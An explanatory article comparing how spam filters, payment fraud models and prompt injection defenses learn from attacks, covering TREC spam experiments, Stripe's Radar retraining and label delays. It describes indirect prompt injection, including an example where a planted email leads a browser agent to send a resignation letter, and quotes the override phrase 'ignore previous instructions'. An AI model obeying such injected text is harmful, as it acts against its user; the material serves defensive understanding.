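# How fast defenders learn from attacks: spam filters, payment fraud models and prompt injection defenses

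## What a defender's feedback loop is, and what prompt injection is

Spam filters and payment fraud models are programs that decide which messages or transactions to let through and which to stop. Email providers, banks and card processors have run them for decades against attackers who keep changing their methods. In a defender's feedback loop, the defender collects recent attacks, adds them to the filter's training examples, and deploys the updated filter. Prompt injection is a newer, similar problem, in which text makes a language model (the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini) follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or of the company that operates the application. Typically the attacker plants the text in a web page or an email that an AI assistant reads while working for somebody else. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes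 ranked lists of software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

If spam and fraud filters stay useful because their owners retrain them constantly, can AI developers defend against prompt injection in the same way? That depends, among other things, on how a defender learns of an attack and how long a change to the defense takes to reach users. It also depends on how fast the older filters actually relearn, which people often assume happens within hours.

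### The loop in four steps

A defender's feedback loop is the repeated process of using attacks on a system to improve its protection. The defender notices an attack, labels it, builds a fix and releases the fix to users. These steps apply to a spam email, a payment with a stolen card and an instruction planted in a web page, though the work each step takes can differ greatly.

The spam loop is built around a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, here "spam" and "legitimate". It usually gives each message a score, such as an estimated probability that the message is spam, and the provider chooses the threshold above which messages go to the spam folder. The classifier learns to score messages from labeled examples, where a label is a verdict such as "spam". A simple early design, the Bayesian filter, counts how often each word occurs in labeled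 spam and in labeled legitimate mail, then combines these counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam.

Suppose a spammer sends a few hundred thousand people a message saying that a parcel is waiting for them and they owe a small customs fee, with a link to a payment page. The provider's classifier was trained on few messages like this, so it lets most of the spam through.

*Noticing.* Some recipients press the "report spam" button. Other copies may land in spam traps, addresses that filtering companies advertise to attract spam. The provider's telemetry, the records it collects from its running system, may also show a burst of nearly identical messages from senders with no history.

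*Labeling.* A report is only one recipient's claim, and people also report newsletters they signed up for. The provider therefore has to decide whether the message is spam, perhaps by weighing the reports against the number of recipients who moved it back to their inbox, or by asking an analyst to look at it. Once the parcel notice is labeled spam, the provider can add it to the training examples.

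*Building the fix.* The provider retrains the classifier by running the learning procedure again on a set of examples that now includes the parcel notice. In a Bayesian filter, this shifts the counts for words such as "parcel" and "customs" toward spam. Real couriers also write about parcels and customs fees, so before release the provider needs to test the new version on legitimate mail and count the false positives, the legitimate messages it wrongly flags.

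*Releasing it.* The provider copies the new classifier to the servers that handle incoming mail. From then on, the parcel notice goes to the spam folder for everybody, including people who never received the first wave. The response time is the total delay across the four steps, from the first use of an attack to protection for all users. When the payments stop, the spammer rewrites the notice, and the provider has to begin again.

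Caution about false positives affects every part of this process. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early-2000s paper on spam as a machine learning problem by Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, argues that a missed spam message causes slight irritation, whereas a lost legitimate message can be critical. For illustration, Fawcett assumed that a false positive is about ten times as bad as a missed spam message. If a message is spam with probability *p*, the expected harm is then *p* from delivering it and 10 × (1 − *p*) from blocking it, so blocking is better only when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. One early filter that Fawcett cites used a threshold of 0.999, which by the same reasoning treats a lost legitimate message as 999 times worse than a delivered spam message. When false positives are this harmful, a defender cannot rush out every fix, because a hasty one may do more damage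 than the attack.

### Why a fixed filter decays

Even a very good classifier would get worse if its provider never updated it after training. The general name for the cause is concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a change in the statistical properties of the incoming data, or in the relationship between the features (the measurable characteristics a classifier uses) and the label.

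*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) uses probability notation to separate the possible changes, where *X* stands for the features of a case and *y* for its label. A change in P(*X*) means that the mix of incoming cases is different, as when an email provider gains many customers who write in another language. A change in P(*y*) means that the proportion of attacks is different. Fawcett describes a user who measured his own mail for a month and found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. A change in P(*y* | *X*) means that the same features now indicate a different label, so older examples mislead. Fawcett notes that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam became common.

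Some of this drift has nothing to do with the filter. In April 2003 spammers flooded the internet with offers of playing cards that depicted "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon abated, and its terms then had little predictive value. But spam and fraud also drift because attackers work against the classifier. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) calls this adversarial drift, in which only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use, and the purpose is to defeat that classifier. The attacker first sends probes to learn what the classifier blocks, then uses the results to build new attacks.

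Early spam filtering shows the pattern. Fawcett recounts that spam once had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which basic filters on message headers could catch. When filters began to scan the body of a message for words such as "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or placed invisible HTML comments inside words. Some filters then removed these insertions and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also added ordinary English words to their messages to confuse filters that relied on word statistics.

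Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, so a defender who trains only on recent attacks may stop catching old ones. The same paper notes that late labels make adapting much harder. A fraud model cannot learn a new pattern until someone has established that the payments were fraudulent.

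*SpamDam* (2024) measured the decay in a classifier for text-message spam. It trained the classifier on spam that people had complained about on social networks, then tested it on messages from later periods. The classifier caught 77.67% of the spam from the first quarter of 2019, 82.6% from the first quarter of 2021 and 70.97% from the first quarter of 2022. The decline was not steady, perhaps because some of the 2021 spam more closely resembled older material. These figures cover one classifier and one collection of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how fast a large email provider's filter would age.

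Fawcett suggested that defenders could respond to adversaries who adapt by concealing their technique, building deception into it, or speeding up the deployment cycle. Speeding up deployment shortens the feedback loop.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The attack works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The application builds this sequence by joining the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files that the task calls for. The model then extends the sequence one token at a time. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that special markers show where each part begins, but that nothing in the architecture keeps the parts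 separate. The model therefore processes a sentence in an email the same way as a sentence from the user, and may act on either.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the application. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might get its customer service bot to recommend a competitor, against the shop's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this concept and listed several routes, including web pages with text hidden from human readers, code in public repositories, and email. It named automated spam detection as one system that could process a hostile email, so a spam filter built on a language model could become a target.

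OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of such an attack, which the company's automated attack system found in tests of the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker sends the user an email that tells the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the text as authoritative, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

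OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the attack to phishing, in which emails trick people into giving away sensitive information. The first step of the loop is different, however, because a person reads a phishing email and may report it, while an injected instruction acts on the model and the user may never open the email that contains it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text into a form on a website and the database behind it executes the text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database never interprets input as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models don't separate instructions from data in this way and may never do so, because they only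 ever predict the next token. He also warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword them endlessly. If there is no structural fix, defenders have to rely in part on detecting attacks and on training models to resist them. Both methods learn from examples, so it matters how many examples defenders can get and how quickly they can use them.

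Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which users themselves prompt a model to break its rules, for example to get instructions for making a weapon, and no third party is attacked. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) treats it as a kind of direct prompting attack. In a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", the programmer Simon Willison (2024) objected to mixing the terms because he kept seeing people write one when they meant the other. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, explains the overlap by noting that a jailbreak is defined by its goal and target, while a prompt injection is defined by how it works. The same wording trick can therefore be used for both.

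Direct injection is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking because the attacker is the user in both. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes the two by what the user wants from the model. A customer who extracts a company's pricing algorithm is committing direct injection, because the disclosure breaks the company's instructions but might be proper in an internal audit. Instructions for a biological weapon are off limits in every context, so a request for them is an attempted jailbreak.

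This distinction affects the feedback defenders get. People who jailbreak a model get what they wanted and have no reason to report it. Indirect injection, like spam and card fraud, has a victim, who would have every reason to complain if they knew what had happened. This makes it the form of prompt injection most comparable to spam and fraud.

### Inside the main model or around it

A developer can place a defense against prompt injection inside the main model or around it. Defending inside the model is called model hardening, which means training the model to ignore injected instructions. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes one version. An automated system generated successful injections against Gemini, and the developers then trained the model to carry out the user's original request in those scenarios. This training changes the model's weights,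 the numerical values that determine all of its behavior.

Defenses around the model don't change its weights. One important kind is the guard classifier, a separate and usually small model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs, much as a spam filter screens mail. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. It also lists adding text to the prompt that reminds Gemini to stick to the user's task, removing suspicious links from its answers, and asking the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. Asking for confirmation can stop an attack that nobody has seen before, and it depends much less on the feedback loop than a classifier does.

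The last two steps of the loop differ between the two locations. A main model handles every task its users bring, so new training against injections might make it worse at something else, and its developers have to check for that before they release a new version. A guard classifier only has to detect injections, and its developers can replace it without changing the main model. OpenAI says it runs automated monitors alongside safety training partly because they "can be updated rapidly" to block new attacks. In December 2025 it described a security update to its Atlas browser that included both a newly trained version of the agent's model and stronger safeguards around it.

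Defenders also differ in whether they can make the change themselves. An email provider owns its filter and can carry out all four steps. In generative AI, NIST observes, one organization often develops a model on which many others build their applications. A company that runs an email assistant on another organization's model may be the first to notice an attack, and it can add a classifier or restrict what the assistant may do. But unless it can train its own version of the model, it has to wait for the developer to harden the original, and the developer may not have seen the attack.

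## How email spam filters learn from user reports

A large email provider runs several filters side by side, and user reports reach them by different routes and at different speeds. When a copy of the parcel notice arrives, the provider can check who sent it, whether it really came from the domain it names, what it contains, and how many similar copies are arriving elsewhere. A click on "report spam" can quickly change the results of some of these checks, while others change only after the provider trains and releases a new model.

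### What the provider checks on arrival

Google has publicly described its spam filter several times. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) lists fixed rules, rules inferred by a learning program, clustering of messages, and a reputation score for each source of mail. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists similar signals: the sending server's IP address (its number on the internet), the domain, whether bulk senders authenticate themselves, and what users do with the messages.

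Google bases the reputation score on counts of spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an IP address or a domain. The counts come from the automatic classifiers' decisions and from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The rest of the system can then use the score, and a message from a source with a very low score goes straight to spam. Suppose the parcel notice comes from a newly registered domain. The content filters catch half of the copies, and some recipients report the others. The domain's score drops, and the provider can then block the remaining copies because of their sender, even if their wording would have passed the content filters.

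For this to work, the provider must verify who sent a message, because anyone can type a courier's address into the "From" line. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. Neither standard shows whether a message is spam. Taylor and colleagues saw spammers adapt by sending from accounts at reputable free email services, whose outgoing mail passes both checks. The spammers used programs to create thousands of these accounts and got people to solve the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block programs.

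Spammers send in bulk, so the provider can also look for copies. A program can compute a short code from a message, called a fingerprint, that is the same for every copy. Once the provider decides that one copy is spam, it can put the fingerprint on a list and block later copies without using a statistical model. An ordinary checksum changes completely when the spammer alters one letter, so a useful fingerprint has to tolerate small edits, for instance by covering only the link in the message. Clustering, which groups similar messages, serves much the same purpose.

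For mail that matches no list, the provider needs a classifier. Kumaran (2019) writes in *Spam does not bring us joy* that every email has thousands of potential signals, which Google's machine learning models consider together. Google reported that models it had recently built with TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day. Some of these came from new domains that hid a little spam in a larger flow of legitimate mail. Sender reputation does little to catch them because they have little history and most of their mail is legitimate.

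### Which messages people report

User reports matter to nearly all of this. Taylor and colleagues write that both the reputation scores and the rule learning "rely heavily on users declaring spam", and Kumaran writes that Gmail's filters "learn from user actions". But the messages people report are an unrepresentative sample of the mail they receive.

Users report spam that reached the inbox and, less often, rescue legitimate mail from the spam folder. They rarely confirm the filter's correct decisions, although a classifier needs examples of those too. The errors are also rare. eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts* (2015) reports Google's estimates that spam made up about 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox and that about 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. If Google's figures are right, a user has about one spam message to report for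 every 1,000 messages in the inbox. A service with more than a billion users still collects many reports, but a small provider with an equally good filter would get very few.

Many people never report spam, which Taylor and colleagues say is dangerous when a campaign starts. Suppose 10,000 copies of the parcel notice reach inboxes and 4,000 recipients report them. If the provider assumes that every unreported message in an inbox is legitimate, its new training set contains 4,000 copies labeled as spam and 6,000 labeled as legitimate. Retraining on that set would teach the classifier to let the notice through. To avoid this, Google used several heuristics to choose training messages, though the paper doesn't specify them. Google also found semi-supervised learning useful, which trains on a few labeled examples together with many unlabeled ones.

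The gap is wider for legitimate mail, since many users rarely open the spam folder. Fawcett thought losing a legitimate message was much worse than receiving spam, but users are less likely to report it. Google could have encouraged people to look for lost mail by sorting the folder by spam score, with the most spam-like messages first. Taylor and colleagues warned that this would also help spammers, who regularly test whether their messages get delivered and could have used the order to see how close each one came to the inbox.

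Users also disagree. Some want a shop's newsletter and others report it, so the same message can correctly be labeled both spam and not spam. One solution is to give each user a personal filter on top of a global one. Virus Bulletin's *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009), an article in a computer security magazine, explains how to do this for a service as large as Yahoo Mail. The classifier scores a message by adding up a shared weight and a personal weight for each word. Stored separately, a million personal sets covering 100,000 words each would require 100 billion weights. The hashing trick avoids this by using a hash function, which turns any input into a number within a fixed range, to assign each word, and each combination of user and word, to a position in one table of fixed size. Some entries end up sharing a weight, which slightly reduces accuracy. The personal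 weights capture unusual tastes, so the global weights reflect what most users agree on. The researchers reported better classification for everyone, including people who label few messages.

### How quickly a report changes the filter

A reputation score can change as soon as the provider updates its counts, without training a new model. Taylor and colleagues wrote that reputations change "very quickly in some circumstances", but didn't say how quickly. Speed matters because in a concentrated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and content of the spam "can evolve hourly". They described responding rapidly to new campaigns as a challenge that Google had not yet solved.

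Retraining the classifier is a separate process, and neither Google nor Microsoft says how often it happens in the documents discussed here. Google's accounts from 2007, 2019 and 2022 all emphasize adapting quickly but give no schedule. In 2019 Kumaran wrote that TensorFlow let the team train different models in parallel and evaluate new ones quickly. This describes how fast Google can experiment, not how often it releases a new filter. Microsoft comes closest to giving a schedule. According to *Zero-hour auto purge*, a page of documentation for its business email service, the company updates its spam and malware signatures "in real-time on a daily basis". The phrase is ambiguous, and it refers to signatures, which are lists of patterns that identify known bad content, rather than to a retrained model.

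Cisco, which sells email filtering, describes in *Big Data in Security* a system that automatically sets the scores of its email rules. Each run trains more than 100 classification models with different settings and combines them into one weighted result. Cisco's engineers spread this computation over many machines to get results sooner, because the output also helps the people who write rules and select training data. Each run is a batch job that processes a whole collection of data at once, unlike a reputation count, which changes with each verdict.

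Google's reputation scores may well change within hours or faster, and a new signature may reach Microsoft's servers on the day somebody writes it. The classifiers may also retrain that often, but these companies haven't published anything that shows it. The common belief that spam filters relearn within hours therefore confuses updating scores and signatures with retraining classifiers.

### Removing messages that users have already received

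Email providers can also act on copies that got through. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge checks mail already in users' mailboxes against new signatures and removes or moves messages the service now considers harmful. So when Microsoft identifies the parcel notice on Tuesday afternoon, it can still protect somebody who received a copy that morning and hasn't opened it.

The purge searches only the last 48 hours of delivered mail and works only on mailboxes that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft has extended the search to the Deleted Items folder. For ordinary spam, the purge acts only on unread messages and by default moves them to the junk folder. It moves phishing messages whether or not the user has read them, and it puts malware in quarantine, where by default only administrators can see it. Users get no notification. Customers' lists of approved senders may override the purge.

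It is harder to confirm that the purge returns wrongly flagged mail to the inbox. Microsoft's *Detect messages with spam or malware using Zero-hour auto purge* states that the system would do this for messages wrongly sent to junk, but the documentation page quoted above doesn't mention it and tells customers to report legitimate messages that the purge has moved by mistake.

Because of the purge, the harm from a slow response depends partly on when people read their mail. A response that takes six hours still protects everyone who opens the parcel notice after that, but not a recipient who paid the false customs fee in the first hour. Payment fraud is harder to repair this way, because the loss occurs with the transaction and the label often arrives much later.

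### What delay cost in the TREC experiments

Researchers have measured the value of prompt reports in public experiments, though these are old. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organizes, ran a spam filter competition from 2005 to 2007. A test program gave each filter real emails one at a time, in chronological order. The filter had to classify each message and score how spam-like it was. In the 2005 competition, according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), the program then revealed the correct label so the filter could learn from it before the next message. This simulates an ideal user who reports every error immediately.

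Real users read their mail in batches and report errors late or never, so the 2006 competition added a test with delayed feedback (Cormack, 2006, *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*). The test program withheld each label for a random interval that averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection, or several days of mail. In 2007 the organizers gave immediate feedback on the first 10,000 messages of a public collection, or the first 20,000 of a private one, and none after that.

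The main error measure is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An error of 0.03% means that the filter puts about 3 in 10,000 pairs of spam and legitimate messages in the wrong order. The measure doesn't depend on the threshold for the spam folder, so it isn't the share of spam that reaches the inbox.

The table gives results for several filters. The 2006 figures come from Cormack's overview and combine four collections totaling about 163,600 messages. The 2007 figures come from Voorhees and Buckland's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008), the proceedings in which Cormack reported that year's results.

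| Test | Filter built by | Error with immediate feedback | Error with delayed or discontinued feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, combined | Fidelis Assis | 0.0295% | 0.1914% |
| 2006, combined | Tufts University | 0.0370% | 0.1079% |
| 2006, combined | Humboldt University | 0.1731% | 0.2013% |
| 2007, public collection | University of Waterloo | 0.0055% | 0.0086% |
| 2007, private collection | Tufts University | 0.0042% | 0.0568% |

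Delay made every filter in the table worse, but the error of the 2006 leader grew more than sixfold while the error of the Humboldt filter grew by only about 16%. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) notes that the Humboldt team had trained its filter extensively before the test and got excellent results in several of the delayed feedback tests. This training is the likely reason for the difference, since a filter that has already learned a lot from older mail seems to depend less on fresh reports. On the public English collection, the Humboldt filter made fewer errors than Assis's when feedback was late (0.1418% against 0.1668%), although it was much worse when feedback was immediate. On one person's mail, though, a filter from the Jozef Stefan Institute did slightly better with delayed feedback than with immediate feedback.

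According to *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007), the 2007 public collection holds 75,419 messages that one server received between 8 April and 6 July 2007. If the mail arrived at a steady rate, the filters got labels for about twelve days and then worked for eleven weeks without any. The best filter's error rose from 0.0055% to 0.0086%. On the private collection, which covers one person's mail over about seven months, the best error rose more than thirteenfold, to about 0.06%. Cormack concluded that delay degraded performance, but that the filters' learning curves showed no substantial "de-learning".

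Partial feedback was a greater problem for some filters. In this test the program gave labels only for mail addressed to some of the recipients, while the filter had to classify everybody's mail. A filter from South China University of Technology had an error of 0.0121% with immediate feedback, 0.0342% when feedback stopped after 10,000 messages, and 0.0719% with partial feedback. The errors for one of Waterloo's filters were 0.0077%, 0.0207% and 0.1087% respectively. In 2006 Cormack had left out a test with missing labels, arguing that it would only amount to a smaller training set. The later results suggest that it also matters whose mail the labels cover, since people who report may receive different mail from people who don't.

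In one test, a filter learned well from few labels by choosing which messages to have labeled. With a quota of 1,000 labels, about 1.3% of the collection, a Tufts filter reached an error of 0.0144%, compared with 0.0103% when it got every label immediately. The best methods requested labels only for messages whose scores were close to the threshold, where a label helps the classifier most. A provider can do something similar by sending analysts the messages its filter is least certain about, instead of waiting for users to report them.

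These experiments probably understate the harm from slow learning in one way, because they replayed mail that spammers had already sent. A real spammer who finds wording that a filter misses will send more of it until the filter changes. The experiments overstate the harm in another way, because each filter learned from one person's or one server's mail, while a large provider can use the first reports from some users to protect all the others. So the ratios in the table don't show how much spam Gmail would let through if its reports arrived a week late.

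### Attacks on the loop itself

Spammers can pose as users to mislead a filter that learns from user reports. Programs that open thousands of accounts to send spam could also open accounts to receive it and click "Not Spam". If enough of these false labels enter the training set, the next version of the classifier will let the spam through. The false labels may also raise the sender's reputation.

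Attackers have tried to feed misleading training data to Google's classifiers. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) distinguishes this tactic, called data poisoning, from designing inputs to evade a classifier. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, reports that the poisoning his team saw most often was model skewing, in which attackers try to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it blocks.

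A provider can limit the damage from wrong reports by trusting some users more than others. Suppose it checks each user's past reports against what it later established about the messages, and finds that a user is right with probability *a*. If users make their errors independently, and spam and legitimate messages are equally likely before any reports arrive, the correct weight for that user's report is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A user who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, and one who is right half the time gets zero. Five users from the 90% group therefore outweigh 25 from the 60% group. If the provider assumes that new accounts with no record are right half the time, their reports have no effect, even if a thousand of them report the same message.

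Attackers can work around this scheme by reporting honestly until their accounts have earned trust. The scheme also assumes that reports are independent, but a spammer's accounts all give the same false answer. The provider has to look for groups of accounts that act together, or limit how much any group can contribute. According to Virus Bulletin, combining personal and global filters also reduces the effect of malicious users on the global filter, because each user's peculiar labels mostly change that user's own weights. This should work best against scattered false reports, because a large group of accounts that all mislabel the same message would look more like a common opinion.

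Attackers can also poison a filter with correctly labeled emails. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a widely used Bayesian filter. The attacker sends the victim spam full of ordinary words, and the victim's system labels it as spam and trains on it. The filter then associates those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The attacker wants the filter to become so annoying that people turn it off and see all the spam.

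The arithmetic explains why a few messages are enough. SpamBayes computes a raw spam score for each word:

*P*(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / (*N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub>*N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*))

Here *N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Take a training set with 5,000 messages of each kind, in which the word "meeting" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 5/55, or about 0.09, so it counts as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. Now add 101 attack messages that all contain "meeting". The word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. An attack email that contains a whole dictionary does this to thousands of words at once.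 (SpamBayes also smooths the scores of rare words, which the example leaves out.)

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of email from the 2005 TREC competition. A version that used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000. The attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined. A provider that limited the length of training messages would have noticed or weakened this version.

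A more focused attack is harder to notice. In the study's example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from reading a competitor's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. In the study's tests, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target message still changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

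They also tried two defenses. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares their errors on a sample of 50 other messages, and repeats this five times. It discards the message if training on it does too much harm. In a preliminary experiment, this caught every dictionary attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because the harm appears only when the competitor's bid arrives, and the sample contains nothing like that bid. The second defense recalculates the filter's thresholds from the data after each round of training. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but nearly all spam moved into the "unsure" category, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

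SpamBayes relies on word statistics alone, while Nelson and colleagues point out that some other filters use such a learner as only one part of a larger system. A filter that also checks reputation and authentication would be harder to disable in this way. But any provider that screens its training data has to do extra work before it can learn from a report. Reject On Negative Impact, for example, requires training ten small filters for each new message.

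## How payment fraud models learn from confirmed losses

Someone who receives the parcel notice can report it within seconds, but someone whose card was stolen may not notice a fraudulent payment until the next statement arrives.

### One payment, from checkout to dispute

Suppose a recipient of the parcel notice types her card number into the fake payment page, and the spammer sells the number online. Such numbers usually cost between $5 and $20, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat, a manager at the payment company Stripe. The buyer uses the number to order a television from an online shop and plans to resell it.

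The shop takes payments through Stripe, whose fraud product is called Radar. Stripe's *How we built it*, a post by one of its engineers, describes a model that uses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment to give it a risk score in under 100 milliseconds. These include whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card and how often banks have declined the card in the past day. According to Stripe's documentation page *Transaction risk prevention*, scores run from 0 to 99, and Radar by default blocks payments that score 75 or more. It treats scores from 65 to 74 as elevated risk but lets those payments through, and on some plans the merchant's staff can review them. The television scores 40, so Radar approves the payment and the shop ships it.

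Stripe can't simply lower Radar's blocking threshold to catch more fraud, because Radar would also block more legitimate payments. Stripe estimates that about 1 in 1,000 online payments is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. If both figures hold for the same million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent and Radar blocks 999 legitimate ones. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

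After the sale, information about the payment can come from several sources.

*Investigator checks.* The quickest labels come from investigators. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system, modeled on one that a payments company uses. Its model ranks payments that have already gone through, and investigators phone the holders of the cards that look riskiest. If the cardholder didn't make the payment, the investigators block the card immediately and usually check its other recent payments. They can make only a few such checks a day.

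Some card networks pass on fraud records from the banks that issue cards. Processors call these records early fraud warnings, but according to Stripe's guide to fraud management, they aren't always early and don't always lead to a dispute.

When a cardholder finds a fraudulent purchase on her statement and disputes it, the processor takes the money back from the shop, which has already lost the goods. This reversal, called a chargeback, is the main confirmed label in card fraud. Manapat says that a cardholder might take a week, two weeks or two months to notice and dispute a payment. The paperwork adds more delay. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that card issuers set a deadline for disputes, which in theory limits how late the label can arrive.

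If nobody disputes a payment within a set number of days, the bank assumes it was genuine. Nearly all "genuine" labels come from this assumption, and nobody has checked them. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training data labeled as genuine.

A chargeback is stronger evidence than a click on "report spam", since the cardholder has made a formal claim and money has moved. But cardholders can also dispute purchases they did make. Merchants also have their own ideas of fraud. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk on how Stripe built its system, says a merchant may call a charge fraudulent even if it never turns out to be fraud. Stripe needed one definition that worked for every merchant. In Manapat's account, the model predicts whether a payment will be charged back for fraud, which Stripe can count.

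### How late the labels are

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long defrauded cards in a real fraud detection system stayed unblocked after the first fraudulent payment. Only 1% were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

Stripe allows more time. Manapat describes a 60-day buffer between the newest payments a model uses and the day it is built. One likely reason is that the cardholder's bank hears the complaint first, while a processor on the merchant's side has to wait for the dispute to reach it.

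The buffer keeps unreported fraud from being labeled as genuine. Without it, a model might train on yesterday's payments, with every payment that hasn't drawn a complaint counted as genuine. If the delays in the 2022 study apply, about 70% of the defrauded cards haven't been blocked by then, so their fraudulent payments are labeled genuine. Google faced the same problem with unreported spam, but an email provider doesn't have to wait two months for most of its reports.

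In Manapat's example, a team trains a model on 31 December using payments from January to September. It sets October's payments aside for testing and leaves out November and December because those payments aren't fully labeled yet. The newest training example is therefore three months old when the model goes live.

Late labels also make it hard to see that a model is failing. Most tools for detecting drift track the model's error rate, which can't be calculated without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites research showing that tools that don't use labels can detect only changes in the mix of incoming cases, P(*X*). The mix changes visibly when thieves start testing thousands of stolen cards with tiny purchases, but hardly changes when they buy televisions at ordinary shops in ordinary amounts. In the second case, the defender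 has to wait for the disputes. Labels arrive even later in consumer lending, where a lender may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower has repaid.

### Daily retraining at Stripe

Stripe has said more than the email providers about how often it retrains its models. When it announced Radar 2.0, a rebuilt version of its 2016 product, Stripe listed "nightly model training" among the improvements and said it trained and evaluated new models daily. In March 2021, Stripe still said on its product page that its infrastructure let it retrain models every day.

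In mid-2022 Stripe redesigned the model. The old version combined a neural network with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many decision trees. XGBoost was hard to spread over many machines, which slowed training. Removing it without a replacement would have cut recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, by 1.5%, so Stripe built a larger neural network with several parallel branches. Training time fell by more than 85%, to less than two hours.

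Stripe's engineers valued faster training mainly because they could run an experiment several times in a working day, when a single run used to last into the night. It also let them train on ten times as many payments, which improved the model significantly. But faster training doesn't shorten the wait for cardholders to notice fraud on their statements. With a 60-day buffer, a model trained on 1 June learns from payments made up to 2 April, and the next night's model adds those of 3 April. If thieves start using a new method on 1 June, the first payments made with it enter the training set on 31 July.

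A defender could shorten the wait for labels by adding each fraud to the training set as soon as somebody confirms it. The recent part of the set would then hold confirmed frauds but no confirmed genuine payments, and the model might learn to recognize recent payments instead of fraudulent ones. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* lists two kinds of method for this problem. Positive-unlabeled learning treats the confirmed frauds as known and all other payments as undecided. Survival modeling estimates how long each payment's label is likely to take to arrive, so a payment that nobody has disputed after fifty days can be treated as more likely to be genuine than one made yesterday.

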